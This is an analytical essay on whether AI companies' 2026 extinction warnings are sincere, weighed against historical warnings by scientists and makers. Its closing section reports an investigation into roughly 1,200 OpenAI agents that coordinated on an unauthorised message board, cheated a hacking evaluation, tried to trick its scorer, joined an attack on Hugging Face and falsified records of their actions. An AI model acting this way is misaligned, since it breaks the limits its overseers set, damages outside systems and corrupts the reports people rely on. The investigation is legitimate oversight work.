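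In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology. His targets were mostly outsiders, such as writers who believed social media companies' boasts about steering people's behaviour and presented that power as a menace. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument about AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who fear it will end the world are promoting the same idea, that the technology is immensely powerful and bound to arrive. A customer who hears that a program is powerful enough to kill everyone will probably assume that it can also do routine office work.

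This charge needs separate evidence that the claims are exaggerated, which is harder to find than it was in 2021 because AI systems can now do far more. The incidents behind the recent alarm are also bad publicity, since a bank that wants software to follow instructions will be wary of agents that break into another company during a test.

Some insiders say their employers played the danger down. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, held with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Vishal Maini, said that when he joined Google DeepMind, nobody at any level would permit external communication about possible human extinction. Herbst remarks that companies don't usually ban their most effective marketing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could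 kill all humans* (2026) quotes a similar claim by Coxon, that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Maini and Coxon want the public to take the danger seriously, so they are not neutral witnesses. Google DeepMind's head signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the ban Maini described had either lapsed by then or did not apply to him.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no product to promote at the time, though the warning may have helped him find donors and staff later.

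### Investors and the stock market

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. An Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News suggests that investors' money was part of what they stood to gain from sounding the alarm. It reports that the companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion and had emphasised responsible development to investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima.

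The charge that the companies are selling caution is more plausible than the one that they are advertising power, because nobody pays extra for the careful maker of a harmless product. A company with a reputation for care therefore profits when people believe in the danger. Quartz made this point about Amodei's January essay, which describes the money at stake in AI as a trap, although his own company earns that money. Quartz also called the timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. The timing is weak evidence, since a company that constantly updates its products will have released something around the date of almost any essay.

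Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist who thinks AI companies lose too much money to justify their valuations, regards their executives' grand predictions as a way to keep investors paying. A warning of catastrophe could serve the same purpose. But it also draws investors' attention to the risk that a government might ban the product or the company might delay it, which is an odd thing to stress before a share sale. The listings may explain why the alarm grew louder in the autumn of 2026, but they cannot explain why it began, since Altman was sounding it more than a decade earlier.

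### Rules that suit the companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. If a law required an audit costing $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it.

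In his January essay, Amodei praised California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early models. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they burden Anthropic but spare the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect.

A company can also benefit by shaping the rules. Herbst relays an Axios report from October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They did not expect Congress to regulate AI before then, so they were hurrying to educate its members, hoping to shape the rules that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said it prepares for a range of scenarios and treats none as inevitable. The report is not enough to establish anyone's motives, because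 a company that sincerely expected a disaster would also want good rules ready.

Companies' responses to particular laws reveal more than their general calls for regulation. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that it should consider a licensing agency for powerful AI. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models, and said such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Associated Press analysis names the November midterm elections as another reason for the alarm. Before those elections, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion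 when a company asks for rules and then resists or weakens the ones proposed.

His inference still goes too far. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that American bans on Sunday alcohol sales were supported both by Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and by bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether the Baptists were right about drinking. An AI company can play both parts, fearing its technology and preferring rules that suit it.

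### Attention drawn away from present harms

Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about surveillance, warfare, hacking or the environmental cost of data centres. This may be partly because nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the press's obsession with doomsday diverts attention from the deadlier problem that America's public-interest regulators no longer function. He would prefer reporters to cover companies that use automation to deny people health care or weaken organised labour.

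The hacking on Shoker's list is a bad example of a neglected harm because it helped to cause the alarm. Forlini thinks Coxon's posts spread further than earlier warnings partly because the attack on Hugging Face had already frightened people. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign that alarm distracts people from such harms, at least among individual readers.

Bode is harsher than Shoker about the researchers, but he does not accuse them of lying. He thinks they "got spooked by their own card tricks", and that Altman and Musk then exploited the fear. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account, in which the fear is a strategy from the start. Bode also says Coxon fears that software will gain full human-level awareness, but Coxon's posts warned of systems that can hack anything and acquire power, which would not require awareness. Bode concedes that the fear of hacking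 is "broadly authentic".

### What the alarm costs

Developers have also taken steps that lost them money or delayed their work. Besides pausing the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. After its models had reached real outside systems, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

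Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

| Act | Cost | Would an insincere company have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing essays and signing statements | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Cutting off internet access in tests | Less realistic tests | Probably, because another escape would be a scandal |
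| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Some lost sales, and publicity about a model that failed safety tests | Perhaps, because releasing the model after the July attack would have been legally risky |
| Pausing training of the most advanced models | Time lost to rivals | Perhaps for a few days, but probably not for months |
| Holding back Claude in 2022 | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Probably not, because hardly anyone outside was asking for caution |

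The later acts are harder to interpret because by then the companies had other reasons to be careful. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026). The suit arose from the attack, not from anyone's warnings, so the alarm can't be blamed for all of OpenAI's legal trouble. But the warnings probably make OpenAI's position worse, because a company that has told the public its systems might escape control will find it awkward to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

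Politicians have also used developers' words against them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause model development until a regulator had written new rules. Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future, the Associated Press reported. If the bill passed, it would do far more damage to the AI companies than to any start-up they might want to keep out. The warnings have also put the companies at odds with Trump, which suggests that the companies care about more than their standing with the current government.

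### Coxon's credibility

Employees can also lose money by giving a warning. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test case because he gave up money and his critics have looked hard for signs that he was insincere.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees start to own their shares after six. Forlini credits him with giving up his shares, though he would not have started to own them for another two months. Anthropic hopes to be worth $2 trillion, so someone who did not believe the warning would probably have waited to get the shares. Coxon said he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if fear made AI companies look more valuable, and would lose if governments adopted the ban he suggested.

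Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He wrote in his first post that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which a Fortune headline above an Associated Press report changed to three years "at the lab". Paddo accepts four months but also cites the Daily Caller, a news site, for a July start, which would mean about ten weeks at most. Other critics say six weeks. Four months is the best-supported figure, since it comes from Coxon and fits his statement that he left two months before vesting. Even at four months, most of his experience was at OpenAI.

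The publicity was more organised than a sudden resignation would suggest. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo reasonably attributes this to a press embargo, which people who leave with a message often arrange. Under an embargo, a newspaper gets a story early and holds it until an agreed time.

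In a later and potentially more damaging report, the technology news outlet Pirate Wires said that a public relations firm called DEY. had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the outlet's announcement of the story to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. One source said that DEY. had also arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent safety campaigner, to coincide with the resignation. If the anonymous sources are right, Coxon was not candid about his publicity, and there is more reason to be careful with anything that rests on his word alone. But the story gives little reason to think that he was advertising for the AI companies, because Soares wants them to stop building superintelligence.

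Other critics complain that Coxon produced no evidence. Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he revealed no inside information or specific wrongdoing. Krietzberg is right, and Coxon has more or less confirmed it. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

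That seems inconsistent with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, but the *Wall Street Journal* article helps explain it. Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He was objecting to any company building such AI under current conditions, so the word "whistleblower" in Mills's headline is misleading.

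Hubinger, Marks and Benton supported Coxon's account of what insiders believe while they still worked at Anthropic, so it does not depend on his word. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan for superintelligence is hard to explain as salesmanship. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called what followed a "preference cascade", in which people state a view they already held once others have stated it. If he is right, the burst of agreement that week suggests that speaking had become easier, not that researchers had suddenly become more afraid.

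### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Coxon stopped, but most of the people who agreed with him did not. Many doubters conclude that those who continued do not mean what they say. Developers usually reply that someone less careful would build the technology anyway. A careful company at the front can study the most capable models, set an example for the industry and advise governments more easily than one that has dropped out.

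This argument predates either company's products. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. By 2017 the founders were afraid of one another, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that the company existed to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence, but that the structure they were discussing could give Musk absolute control over such a system. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

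Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Coxon, quoted in Fortune (2026), says Anthropic's staff are now "locked in a race to get there first" because of the same reasoning. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake.

Someone who accepts this reasoning can be terrified of AI and still work on it, so continuing to build it does not prove that the fear is insincere. But the belief is suspiciously convenient, because it lets people keep their salaries and shares. Its strongest form, that one's own company is the most responsible, cannot be true of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

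The argument also holds only if an extra competitor does not make the race much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the careless one leads. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of leading, the average risk falls to 15 per cent. But suppose the added competition leaves everyone less time for safety and raises both risks by a third. The average is then 20 per cent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. If competition raised the risks by more than that, joining would make catastrophe more likely.

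*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of this problem. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can more information, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take more risks.

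The events of 2022 look rather like the model. Anthropic was keeping Claude private, but OpenAI heard that its rival was working on a chatbot. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that this helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT quickly. ChatGPT's success then alarmed Google's managers, who rushed out their own chatbot. Anthropic's restraint was probably sincere, but the company's existence still made a competitor move faster. It is impossible to say how much later today's models would have arrived without OpenAI or Anthropic.

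Herbst argues that fear of rivals still drives the companies. He writes that for a decade their leaders mostly worried about which person would control the technology, and only recently have they also begun to worry that nobody will. He tried to measure the change by having language models label pronouns in long interviews with six people in the field. The four researchers among them referred to AI as "they" about four times in ten in earlier interviews and seven times in ten in September 2026. Herbst admits that the September interviewers had asked about extinction directly, which may explain part of the rise. His larger claim that the new fear has not displaced the old one fits what Coxon told Mills. Coxon said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

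If rivals are the only reason a company keeps building, it should be willing to stop when they do. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises something close to this. It says OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that came near to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it is still competing with Anthropic. Its talks with Anthropic and Google about a joint pause are a better sign that it would stop, though talks don't commit any of them to pausing. Amodei could not justify continuing to build by citing rivals alone, because he considers a halt undesirable as well as infeasible.

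### Sincere people can be wrong

Thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Some left their crops in the fields or gave away their belongings, so they plainly meant it. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned against his rivals' alternating current, calling it deadly. He had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but high-voltage wires were killing people in New York.

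The money Coxon gave up is good evidence that he believes his warning, and Anthropic's hopes for its share sale are a good reason to check what its executives say. Neither fact is evidence about whether people can keep control of a superintelligence, which depends on how such a system would behave and what its operators could do about it.

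## What became of earlier makers' warnings

Scientists and engineers feared their own work long before AI. Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, writes that people who pose a threat rarely ask others to stop them. Still, enough have done so that AI developers can be compared with real makers instead of Victor Frankenstein, whose fate a novelist chose. The real outcomes are less helpful than they might seem, because many of them could not have shown whether the makers were right.

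### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause another, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Nobody could test this safely, so the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had to calculate whether it could happen.

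Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, and where they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case. The losses were still greater at every temperature, but only by a factor of 1.6 at the temperature with the smallest margin. Reaching that temperature would have taken a far bigger bomb than anyone was planning. They still called further work "highly desirable" because so little of the argument rested on experiments.

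The first test was in July 1945, a year before this paper. Several physicists had found strong arguments during the war that ignition would not happen. Jason Matheny was therefore too harsh when, as director of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, he said that physicists worked out why it was impossible only after the test. But Teller admitted in October 1945 that the wartime arguments had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

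They also left conflicting accounts of the odds. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled that Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* contrasts this with a denial from Hans Bethe, the project's chief theorist, who wrote in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and had never been a matter of probability. Soon after the war, though, Bethe had told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

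The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students now want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. (The article gives Compton's odds as one in three million, one-ninth of Buck's figure.) Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, above 10 per cent, is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. But the two numbers are hardly comparable, because Compton's colleagues had equations for colliding nuclei, while AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate what a superintelligence would do.

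The world's survival in 1945 is weak evidence about whether the fear was reasonable, because nobody would have been left to record a different outcome. Later physics is much better evidence. In 1979 two physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

Weapons scientists got a different calculation badly wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would stay inert. It reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Any figure like three in a million leaves out the chance of a similar mistake in the calculation, which may be the larger risk.

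### A forecast that governments ignored

In June 1945 seven scientists at Compton's laboratory tried to predict how the bomb would affect world politics. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against using it on Japan without warning. They wanted the United States to demonstrate it first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust that countries needed to agree on international control. Without such control, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. Other nations might overcome America's head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten.

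The scientists claimed no authority on international affairs, but they knew how hard the bomb was to build. They reasoned that foreign physicists already understood the basic science and that a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested its first in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

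Franck and colleagues were less accurate in their other predictions. The Soviet Union took about three decades to match the number of American warheads. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT to take ten years, but the first test reached that power five weeks later. They also thought that the arms race would probably end in a nuclear war, and that without an international agreement a country could protect itself only by scattering its cities and industry. No such war has happened so far, and no country has scattered its cities and industry. They were right about how quickly other physicists could catch up, which was close to their own expertise, but less reliable about how governments would behave afterward.

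Their advice had almost no chance, because the committee advising the government had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck's report reached Washington on 12 June, and the committee rejected a demonstration, according to La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. Military censors inked out parts of the text, and one changed "million" to "thousand" where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

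Nobody acted on the report's warning, and the arms race it predicted followed. Because its advice was never tried, we can't know whether it would have prevented the race. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb before Hiroshima, with help from spies, so a demonstration might have changed nothing. Sixty years later, Vaynman (2005) found that governments had still not settled the report's questions about controlling fissile material and restraining an arms race.

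### The biologists who stopped

An outsider prompted a well-known pause in scientific research. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about an experiment that Paul Berg planned at Stanford. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) describes Pollack's worry that the result might cause cancer in people. Berg postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff would be safe.

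Other researchers soon moved genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

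About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that the work could resume under strict rules. They agreed that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, a principle that *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* quotes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in 1976. The required precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

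Some people opposed caution from the start. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would use up grants and slow cancer research, so scientists who believed in that mission ought "to accept some risk", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records.

Researchers then tested the fear directly. In 1979 an NIH team reported that it had put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which caused hardly any infections. The NIH relaxed its rules as such results came in. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) judges that the fear of "Frankenstein-type microbes" was greatly overstated, but notes that the NIH also strengthened the guidelines in some areas.

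Berg agreed in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but he defended their choice because they had no data. In 2015 he said the committee had believed there was "little or no risk", but nobody could say it was zero. AI Impacts quotes both remarks. If Berg remembered correctly, the moratorium is poor evidence that the biologists were frightened. Makers may ask for a pause because they do not know how dangerous something is, without thinking it probably is.

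This outcome is a better test of the warning than most because the NIH loosened its rules in steps, and biologists then did a vast number of experiments with little containment and no resulting epidemic. The same record would be much weaker evidence against the warning if the strictest rules had stayed in place everywhere. It still provides little evidence about the most hazardous experiments, which laboratories continue to restrict.

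In October 2026 a reader's letter in Newsday, *Convene before AI runs amok*, urged AI companies to hold a meeting like the biologists' 1975 one. AI researchers had already met at Asilomar in January 2017 and agreed on 23 principles. The NIH could withhold money from any biologist who broke its rules, but no single funder has that power over AI companies.

### The language model that OpenAI held back

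In February 2019, OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, its language model with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to impersonate others or to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and admitted that it might be mistaken, but news stories described an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

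In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported that people found the model's text fairly convincing, that outside researchers had shown how extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and that its own detection software caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looked unfounded for that particular model after nine months, and sceptics often cite it as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. But OpenAI had no good way to count misuse, because successful fakes are hard to spot. The delay in releasing the full model probably did not prevent much harm, since two graduate students published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The warning was early, but it has held up better as a prediction of where the technology was going, because people now use more capable models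 for spam, scams and propaganda. OpenAI was not warning about extinction or about losing control of GPT-2, so the episode is weak evidence about those fears in either direction.

### Things that nobody has built

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials first. Drexler warned that an accident with such machines could destroy all life, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". He was the technology's leading theorist and advocate, but no one had built such a machine.

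In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that molecular factories would not need machines that can copy themselves in the wild, because fixed equipment would work better and could not run loose. They thought that somebody would have to design a dangerous replicator on purpose, and that new kinds of weapon were a more pressing problem. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo".

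Drexler changed his mind because he had thought of a better design, not because of an experiment. The danger of grey goo had come largely from the old design. He largely withdrew the warning, and it has never been tested, because nobody has built either design.

Mirror-image bacteria do not exist yet. Many molecules of life could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers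 not to try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

One of the 38 was Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who gave up her work towards a mirror cell. She and her co-authors also published a technical report of about 300 pages so other scientists could check their reasoning. Scientists discussed the problem at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on making mirror cells. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down, but some of the tools for producing them would also help someone build a mirror bacterium.

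Researchers can test parts of this warning, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules, but testing all of it would require making the thing they fear. If everyone follows the advice, there will be no outcome to judge the warning by.

### Makers who knew and denied it

Cigarette companies had good evidence of harm and concealed it. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for his employer and found that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The next January the leading American tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, telling the public that they believed their products did not injure health.

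In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, drew on the major companies' internal documents in ruling that they had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

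A manufacturer's reassurance is therefore almost worthless when the truth would ruin its sales. That does not make a manufacturer's alarm true.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, confirmed just four of the 88 alleged false alarms they found by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had later become highly confident that it did not exist. Critics of regulation, by contrast, tend to think that tobacco is the exception and that needless panic is more common.

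In one of the four, the US Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 that the country should plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return. Two others were the warning label the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 and American regulators' reluctance to let companies irradiate food to kill germs.

The fourth was swine flu. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976 and one died. The virus resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and until then every new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and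 storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for instance, did damage some mountain forests in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner thought the science was still unsettled for about another third, such as the long-term use of mobile phones. In the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one part of the danger, or the precaution had created new risks.

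Of the cases that the review treats as settled, roughly 30 were real and 4 were false, so about one in eight was a false alarm. That is a low share for a collection drawn largely from the critics' own examples. Dividing the 4 by all 88 alarms would understate the share, because the 88 include unsettled cases. The review also does not count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as a false alarm, although large studies found no link, because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

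Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the reviewers were too quick to call risks real, sometimes treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. This is a serious criticism of the "real" third, but it does not add many false alarms, because failing to prove a risk does not disprove it. The review shows that critics often declare a danger imaginary too soon. It can't show how often makers are right, since most of these alarms came from outside scientists, officials and campaigners.

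### Why the record gives no success rate

A sceptic could count one success among the makers' six warnings, the forecast of an arms race. A supporter could exclude grey goo and mirror bacteria as untested, credit OpenAI with foreseeing the misuse of language models, and count two successes in four. The supporter might even count three, because the physicists who worried about the atmosphere also did the work that showed the worry was unfounded. Since all these counts are defensible, none is much use for estimating the danger of AI.

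Six famous cases are not a fair sample, because people remember warnings that were dramatic or were followed by a disaster or an embarrassment. Historians will not hear of the engineer who correctly worried about a valve, found a crack in it and replaced it, or of the one who worried about a sound valve and forgot about it a week later.

It is also hard to judge a warning that people took seriously. Suppose a maker puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent. If nobody takes precautions and no disaster happens, that outcome had a probability of 0.5 on the maker's estimate and 0.99 on the sceptic's. The likelihood ratio is about 0.5, which is some evidence against the maker. If everyone instead takes precautions that remove nine-tenths of the danger, the probabilities of no disaster become 0.95 and 0.999, and the ratio is 0.95. The sceptic will probably claim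 to have been right, but the outcome is then only very weak evidence against the maker's estimate.

In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meat, can form substances in the body that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, so American officials did not ban them but made producers use less and add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Critics later called the affair an unfounded scare, according to Hansen and Tickner, but by then producers had changed the meat that caused the concern.

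Comparing places that took precautions with places that did not can sometimes help show whether the precautions were needed. Before 2000, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few serious failures followed, even in Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less. Some of the money was therefore probably wasted, although both countries benefited from software that others had fixed. Nobody could make such a comparison for a danger that threatens every country at once.

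Most of these warnings also concerned something much narrower than extinction, such as an arms race, an infected laboratory worker or a flood of spam. The claim that AI might kill everyone cannot be judged simply by how those warnings turned out.

The cases are more useful for showing what makers based their fears on. Franck and his colleagues knew how quickly another country's physicists could repeat their work, and a developer who predicts what AI agents will be able to do next year is in a similar position. Berg's committee admitted it had no data, which is closer to the position of a developer who estimates the odds of extinction.

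## How the developers' fears compare with other evidence

In 2026, AI companies let outside investigators read some of their internal records, and a government institute tested models before their release. Readers can therefore compare several of the developers' fears with what others found. The evidence is good for some dangers and limited for others, and for extinction it is almost entirely surveys and forecasts.

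### Agents that exceed their limits

Outsiders have studied the July attack on Hugging Face more closely than any other incident. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what its agents had done and why. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

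In a post summarising the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reported that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents meant to be working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking ability. The attack grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined it. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, they most often said they joined to learn how the automatic scorer operated so that they could trick it. Others joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to get login details. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

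This confirms the fear that many copies of a model can break rules together without being asked, even when little more than a test score is at stake.

The investigation was narrow. Nearly all the records came from a single week. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems had continued after 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its account of the incident. METR took no payment. Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot".

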